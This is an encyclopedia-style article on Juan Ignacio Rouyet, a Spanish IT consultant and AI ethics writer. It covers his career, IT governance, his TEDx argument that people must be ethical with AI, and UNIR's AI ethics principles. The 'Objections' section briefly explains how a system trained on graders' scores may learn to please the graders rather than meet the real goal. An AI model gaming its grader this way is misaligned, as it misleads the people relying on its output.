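# Juan Ignacio Rouyet: IT consultant, university lecturer and writer on AI ethics

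## Training, consulting, teaching and work in AI ethics associations

Juan Ignacio Rouyet is a Spanish technology consultant and university lecturer who writes and speaks in Spanish about the ethics of artificial intelligence. He has worked as a consultant at the firm Quint and taught at the Universidad Internacional de La Rioja (UNIR), a Spanish online university. He has been president of We The Humans, a Spanish think tank on AI ethics. He also gave the TEDx talk *Estupidez artificial* ("Artificial stupidity", 2023) and has written articles for the magazines Digital Biz and esglobal.

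Most of the public record of Rouyet's career consists of two speaker biographies of a few sentences each. He wrote one, dated 20 April 2021, in the first person for the Digital Enterprise Show, a technology trade event (Rouyet, 2021). The other accompanies the 2023 talk. Neither gives the year he started any post.

### IT governance and IT service management

IT governance is how an organisation's leaders decide what its information technology is for, who is responsible for it and how to check on it. In *Gobierno de las tecnologías de la información*, García Peñalvo (2018) gives engineering students at the University of Salamanca a similar definition, quoted from the international standard ISO/IEC 38500: the system by which an organisation directs and controls its present and future use of IT. For example, a hospital board is governing IT when it decides whether to buy triage software that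 ranks arriving patients by urgency, and names the person responsible for the rankings.

IT service management means planning, delivering and supporting technology day to day as a service to its users. Once the hospital has bought the triage system, service managers repair faults, install updates, help nurses who cannot log in, and agree with the emergency department on how quickly they must restore the system after a failure.

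A hospital can do well at either governance or management and badly at the other. For example, its triage software might never go down even though the board has not settled whether a nurse may overrule it. García Peñalvo compares governance to seeing the forest and management to seeing the tree. International standards also separate the two, with ISO/IEC 38500 covering governance and ISO 20000 covering the management of IT services.

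The Salamanca course also includes a set of four questions, from a framework by José Antonio Ojeda, for judging whether spending on technology is worth it. Applied to the hospital, they run roughly as follows:

- Is a triage system the right project, given what the hospital is trying to achieve?
- Does it fit the hospital's existing structure, procedures and technology, such as its patient records?
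- Is the hospital carrying out the project efficiently, with staff who can run and support the system?
- Is the hospital getting the benefit it expected, for instance shorter waits for the sickest patients?

Service management is mostly relevant to the third question. The hospital's leaders must answer the first themselves, however good their technical support is.

In practice, leaders have often left such questions to the technology department. García Peñalvo reports that only 26% of business executives fully supported or led decisions about IT, although 72% of senior managers rated the fit between business strategy and IT strategy as good or very good. The average maturity of organisations' IT governance rose from 1.99 in 2003 to 2.67 in 2007 on a five-point scale. These figures are old, but they describe the years in which the field was establishing itself. Some come from a 2008 publication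 by the IT Governance Institute, an industry body that promotes the practice. The governance writer Mark Toomey, whom García Peñalvo quotes at length, attributes the problem to board discussions led by specialists, who talked about the technology when the board needed to discuss its use.

### Education

In the 2021 biography, Rouyet describes himself as "PhD in Computer Science and Telecommunications Engineering". This may mean a single doctorate spanning both fields, or a doctorate in computer science and an engineering degree in telecommunications, which is a separate qualification in Spain. He gives no university, year or thesis title, and the 2023 biography omits his education. The only source for the doctorate is therefore his own statement, without a thesis record to confirm it.

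IT governance was a plausible field for a telecommunications engineer. For example, *Análisis y estudio sobre el gobierno y gestión de los servicios TI* (Santiago Ramírez, 2010) was a telecommunications engineering final project on this subject at a school in Leganés, outside Madrid. The project was part of an observatory run by itSMF España, the Spanish branch of a professional association for IT service management. It analysed a 2008 survey of organisations operating in Spain, prepared a second survey for 2010, and reviewed the books, academic papers and trade magazines on the subject.

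Santiago Ramírez wrote that the reason for the project was that many organisations did not know how to get more out of the technology they already had, or how to invest in new technology so that it served their goals. Private firms sold studies of the question, but most Spanish businesses could not afford them.

### Posts in 2021 and 2023

The two biographies give the following picture. The second is less formal than the first and has only one job title in it.

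| | April 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting | Director of Delivery at Quint | Helps Quint's customers "get along with technology"; no title given |
| Teaching | Director of the Master in Technological Entrepreneurship at UNIR | Leads UNIR students towards "sustainable and ethical entrepreneurship"; no title given |
| AI ethics | President of We The Humans | President of We The Humans |
| Writing | Digital Biz | Digital Biz and esglobal |
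| Source | Rouyet | Rouyet |

Rouyet combined consulting, teaching and the presidency in 2021 and was still doing so in 2023, so he had not left consulting for AI ethics by then. He probably started in consulting and added the ethics work later, but this can't be confirmed without starting dates.

No later biography has been found, so there is no record of his posts for more than three years, up to December 2026. These two texts are not enough to confirm that he is still Quint's director of delivery or president of We The Humans.

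### Quint

Rouyet calls the firm "Quint". This is very likely Quint Wellington Redwood, a consultancy with its head office in Amsterdam and a branch in Spain, though the identification rests on the name and on the similarity between the firm's business and his. The Standard CIO (2010), a trade publication, described the company as working in more than 49 countries on governance and strategy, service management, and "sourcing" (deciding what technology work an organisation should do itself and what it should buy from outside). It sold consulting, measurement and training.

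The article reported that Quint had promoted Antonio Crespo de la Mata, its head for Spain and Portugal, to lead Latin America except Brazil as well. He was to run the whole region from Madrid. The article does not mention Rouyet, so it does not show whether he had joined the firm by then.

A director of delivery at a consultancy is usually responsible for the quality, staffing and timing of the projects the firm has sold. If the title had its ordinary meaning at Quint, this was Rouyet's job in 2021. He does not describe his duties, beyond the remark about helping customers get along with technology, or name a client or project. He also mentions no publication or talk on IT governance, and all the writing and speaking he lists is for a general or business audience.

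### UNIR

In 2021 Rouyet directed UNIR's master's degree in technological entrepreneurship (founding businesses built on technology). Running a degree is partly an administrative job, and the title doesn't show which courses he himself taught.

In his 2023 TEDx biography, Rouyet no longer names the master's, and he describes the entrepreneurship he leads his students towards as "sustainable and ethical". The new wording could reflect a change in the programme, a different course, or just a description adapted for a TEDx audience. It does show that he wanted people to see ethics as part of his teaching as well as his work at the think tank. Neither biography lists a course specifically on AI ethics.

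### We The Humans

The think tank aims to promote public debate on the use and proper development of AI and to help organisations develop and adopt AI ethics, according to *We The Humans*, an undated page from its partner institution, the French school aivancity.

Public debate calls for talks and articles, which Rouyet has produced. Helping an organisation adopt AI ethics is closer to consulting, and most of it would be familiar to a consultant in IT governance. Someone has to turn a general principle into a rule that staff can follow, then make a particular person responsible for enforcing it. At the hospital, the principle might be that software should not decide alone who waits, and the rule might be that a nurse reviews every ranking the triage system produces. The hospital would still have to find time for nurses to do this. It is harder to establish how much of this work We The Humans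 has done, because the school's description lists no client organisations, publications or results.

aivancity says the partnership provides for "extensive international collaboration" towards trustworthy and responsible AI. The school does not specify any joint courses, research projects or staff exchanges, or say when the agreement began. It also does not mention Rouyet, so whether he helped arrange the partnership is unknown.

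Rouyet was president of the think tank We The Humans by April 2021 and still held the post in 2023. It is unclear when the think tank began, whether he founded it, how many members it has or who funds it. He described his role in a single phrase that was nearly the same in both years. In 2021 he wrote that at We The Humans "I seek a more human AI".

### OdiseIA

OdiseIA, a better-known Spanish association in the same field, studies the social and ethical impact of AI. In an interview with Casado (2026), *Idoia Salazar (OdiseIA): La humanidad desaparecerá, pero si no aprovecha la IA*, its president, Idoia Salazar, argued that the world cannot deal with climate change or health crises without the best technology available. According to the headline, humanity will disappear if it fails to make use of AI.

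There is no confirmation that Rouyet ever belonged to OdiseIA. He lists other affiliations in both biographies but not OdiseIA, though a membership that began after 2023 would not appear there.

Rouyet may be confused with Juan Ignacio de Arcos, a different man whom the business directory The Org lists as "socio" at OdiseIA. The Spanish word can mean either a partner in a firm or a member of an association. De Arcos directs executive programmes in data and AI at the Escuela de Organización Industrial, a Spanish business school, and advises the machine learning company BigML, posts unconnected with Rouyet's.

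### The turn to AI ethics

In his 2021 biography, Rouyet calls himself "first and foremost a digital humanist", by which he means someone who wants technology to serve human ends that people have chosen. He warns that if people do not think about what they want from technology, machines will do it for them. In the 2023 biography, he adds that technology should make people "kinder, more joyful, more artistic". He does not explain in either biography how or why he came to AI ethics, and he mentions no project that went wrong and no book or event that changed his mind.

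His consulting does suggest one possible route. In Toomey's account of IT governance, as García Peñalvo teaches it, demand (the use an organisation wants to make of technology) should govern supply (the technology that specialists provide). Toomey complains that the industry has put most of its effort into improving supply. Rouyet gives a similar warning about society rather than the firm, saying that people must work out what they want before the technology determines it for them. The six principles of ISO/IEC 38500 take a similar approach. The first is responsibility, under which an organisation sets out who answers for providing technology and who for using it, and gives those people the authority to act, and the last is human behaviour.

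After years of putting such questions to clients, Rouyet could have moved on to AI ethics without much change of outlook. He does not make this connection in either biography, though, and may have come to the subject another way, such as through his students at UNIR or his writing.

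## The argument that people, not machines, must be ethical

Rouyet gave the talk *Estupidez artificial* at TEDxUNebrija, a TEDx event at Nebrija University in Madrid. The university lists the twelve-minute talk under 2023. Its two-sentence published summary translates roughly as follows: AI seems to be like us, and we worry about whether it is ethical, but perhaps we should attend to how we ourselves can be ethical with AI. The two main Spanish verbs, *preocupar* (to worry) and *ocuparse* (to deal with something), are related, so the contrast is partly between worrying and acting.

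The summary includes none of Rouyet's examples and no explanation of the title. "Artificial stupidity" could refer to machines that only look intelligent, or to people who stop thinking because a machine will do it for them. He may develop the argument in his articles for Digital Biz and esglobal, but in his biographies he names only the magazines, not the articles, and mentions no book.

"Ethical with AI" is also ambiguous. It could mean using AI well or treating AI itself well, as one might be honest with a friend. The first is much more likely, because in the accompanying biography Rouyet describes his aim as technology that makes people better and mentions no duties towards machines.

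### The argument in steps

The summary is too short to contain a full argument. The table below fills in the missing steps and marks which ones are reconstruction.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| AI seems to be like us. | Talk summary, 2023 |
| We worry about whether it is ethical. | Talk summary, 2023 |
| The likeness is misleading. AI does not choose its own purposes, so it cannot be ethical or unethical as a person can. | Reconstruction |
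| If people do not think about what they want from technology, machines will do it for them. | Rouyet's biography, 2021 |
| People can choose how they build, buy and use AI. | Reconstruction |
| So people should perhaps attend to how they themselves are ethical with AI. | Talk summary, 2023 |

The likeness in the first step is easy to recognise. UNIR's *2025 Declaration for an Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education*, for instance, classes generative AI as "general or strong" AI, meaning machines that perform intellectual tasks much as humans do.

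The third step is the most open to dispute, and Rouyet may not hold it. The word "seems" suggests that he doubts the likeness, but he could reach the same conclusion without denying that machines might one day be ethical. People control their own conduct more directly than they control a machine's character, so they have reason to start with their own conduct. This weaker argument also fits the word "perhaps" in the summary.

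The third step is also in some tension with the 2021 warning, because a machine without purposes of its own cannot literally decide what people want. The warning makes more sense if it means that the choices already built into a system take effect when a buyer has not decided what the system is for.

Rouyet calls himself a "digital humanist", which suggests what he means by "ethical". He wants technology to improve the people who use it, which is a more demanding standard than avoiding harm. By that standard, software that sorted job applications without error could still be bad if it made recruiters careless about applicants. He doesn't explain how anyone would measure such improvement, or who would settle a disagreement about what makes a person better.

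### Three questions in one

The question of whether AI is ethical can mean at least three things: whether a machine can be a moral agent, who is responsible for what it does, and how people can make its behaviour acceptable. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others.

Suppose a firm receives 2,000 job applications and buys software to score them. The software compares each applicant with people the firm has hired, most of whom had unbroken careers. It therefore gives low scores to applicants, mostly women, who took several years off to raise children. A recruiter reads only the fifty highest-scoring applications.

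A moral agent can understand reasons for and against an act and can fairly be blamed for what it does. It would be odd to blame a scoring program, but the case is less obvious for a system that can discuss its reasons at length. An article in Telos, the magazine of Spain's Fundación Telefónica, treats this as an old question about whether the things people make can inherit or reflect their makers' ethical side.

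The developer trained the software on past hiring decisions, the head of personnel bought it without testing it, and the recruiter accepted the list. All three could bear some of the blame even if the software were a moral agent, just as an employer can be responsible for what its staff do.

The firm can act without deciding whether the software is a moral agent. It could compare the scores of similar applicants with and without career breaks, have someone read a sample of the rejected applications, have the developer retrain the software, or stop using it.

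Rouyet's advice best answers the question about moral agency. A firm that spent its time debating whether its software had a conscience would neglect steps it could take immediately. But people who ask whether AI is ethical often just want to know whether it treats people fairly, and a firm that wants to behave ethically has to ask that about the hiring software.

The Telos article comes closer to Rouyet's concern when it discusses delegation. It argues that the value of an ethical answer depends on the reasoning behind it, so people who take an answer from AI without weighing the arguments hand over their autonomy. The recruiter who accepts the fifty names without examining them does this, even if the list is fair.

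### Objections

One objection is that AI systems can behave badly in ways that no user chose. The recruiter might be fair to all fifty people on the list and never learn about the others. UNIR acknowledges in its declaration that opaque models can produce untraceable biases and serious errors that neither users nor creators notice.

Training can also give a system aims that its developers did not intend. Training a system on a grader's scores reinforces whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer wanted. Hiring software trained this way on recruiters' ratings might learn to produce lists that recruiters like instead of lists of the best applicants, even if the recruiters had good intentions.

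Another objection is that developers now try to give models values directly. *Claude's new constitution* (2026), which the AI company Anthropic uses in training, sets out how its Claude models should act and why. If a model's ethical behaviour depends partly on its design, it seems strange to tell the designers to worry about their own ethics instead of the model's. Still, Anthropic asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its own ethical judgement for now, because training may have left Claude with flawed values.

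A good reply to both objections is that developers are people too. They choose the training data and the grading, write down the values, and decide when a system is ready to release. *Biases and ethics in artificial intelligence* (Garcia Taboada, 2026) reports a related argument by Ignacio del Carril, a philosopher at Universidad Austral in Argentina. He argues that AI is not neutral, because people make it and it carries the biases of its creators and its training data. He is especially concerned about decisions in areas like health and finance, where a system may reflect a ranking of some human lives above others.

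According to the reply, people remain responsible even for failures they did not foresee, since someone still decided how much to test the system and whether to keep it running. However, "we should be ethical with AI" then applies very differently to different people. A developer can change how the hiring software learns, while an applicant may not even know that the firm uses it.

Rouyet does not make this reply in the talk's summary or in either biography, though he may have made it in the talk itself. The summary's "we" could cover developers as well as users, but it does not distinguish their duties.

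### Rules for organisations

Rouyet does not mention regulation in these texts either, or say how a company should govern its use of AI. The closest he comes to this subject is through his work as president of We The Humans, which helps organisations adopt AI ethics.

UNIR, where he has taught, published a declaration of its position in 2023 and revised it in September 2025. The 2025 version lists Daniel Burgos, a vice-rector, as editor, along with six contributors and five people in the acknowledgements. Rouyet is not among them, so the declaration is not evidence of his views.

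The declaration covers UNIR and the other institutions in its parent group, Proeduca. It has seven principles, all of equal weight:

- **Social contribution:** AI projects should serve the interests of society or of the sector that uses them.
- **Fairness:** AI should not discriminate, and the group should avoid bias in products it buys as well as those it builds.
- **Capacity building:** staff and students should receive training in responsible use and in the risks of generative AI.
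- **Human oversight:** competent staff should control AI and make the final decision.
- **Confidentiality:** the group should protect personal data and its own documents.
- **Transparency:** AI-generated content should carry a clear label and be traceable.
- **Sustainability:** the group should keep energy use and environmental damage as low as it can.

Human oversight is closest to Rouyet's argument. UNIR describes AI as a support tool that should not replace individual responsibility. According to UNIR (2024), when Burgos presented the earlier declaration in Logroño in February 2024, he also said that generative AI allows unprecedented autonomy but that a person should make the decisions.

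The fairness and transparency principles go further than the talk's summary, because they set requirements for the systems themselves. Under these principles, a university would have to check a marking tool for bias even if its lecturers used the tool conscientiously, and even if it had bought the tool from an outside company.

UNIR's own warning about errors that users do not notice raises a difficulty for human oversight, because a lecturer with the final say over a grade can correct only the mistakes he or she sees. UNIR addresses this with an internal audit system under a multidisciplinary committee, which periodically checks compliance with the principles and proposes corrections. The declaration reports no audit results. UNIR leaves operating rules to separate documents, such as a 2024 guide to using generative AI in research.
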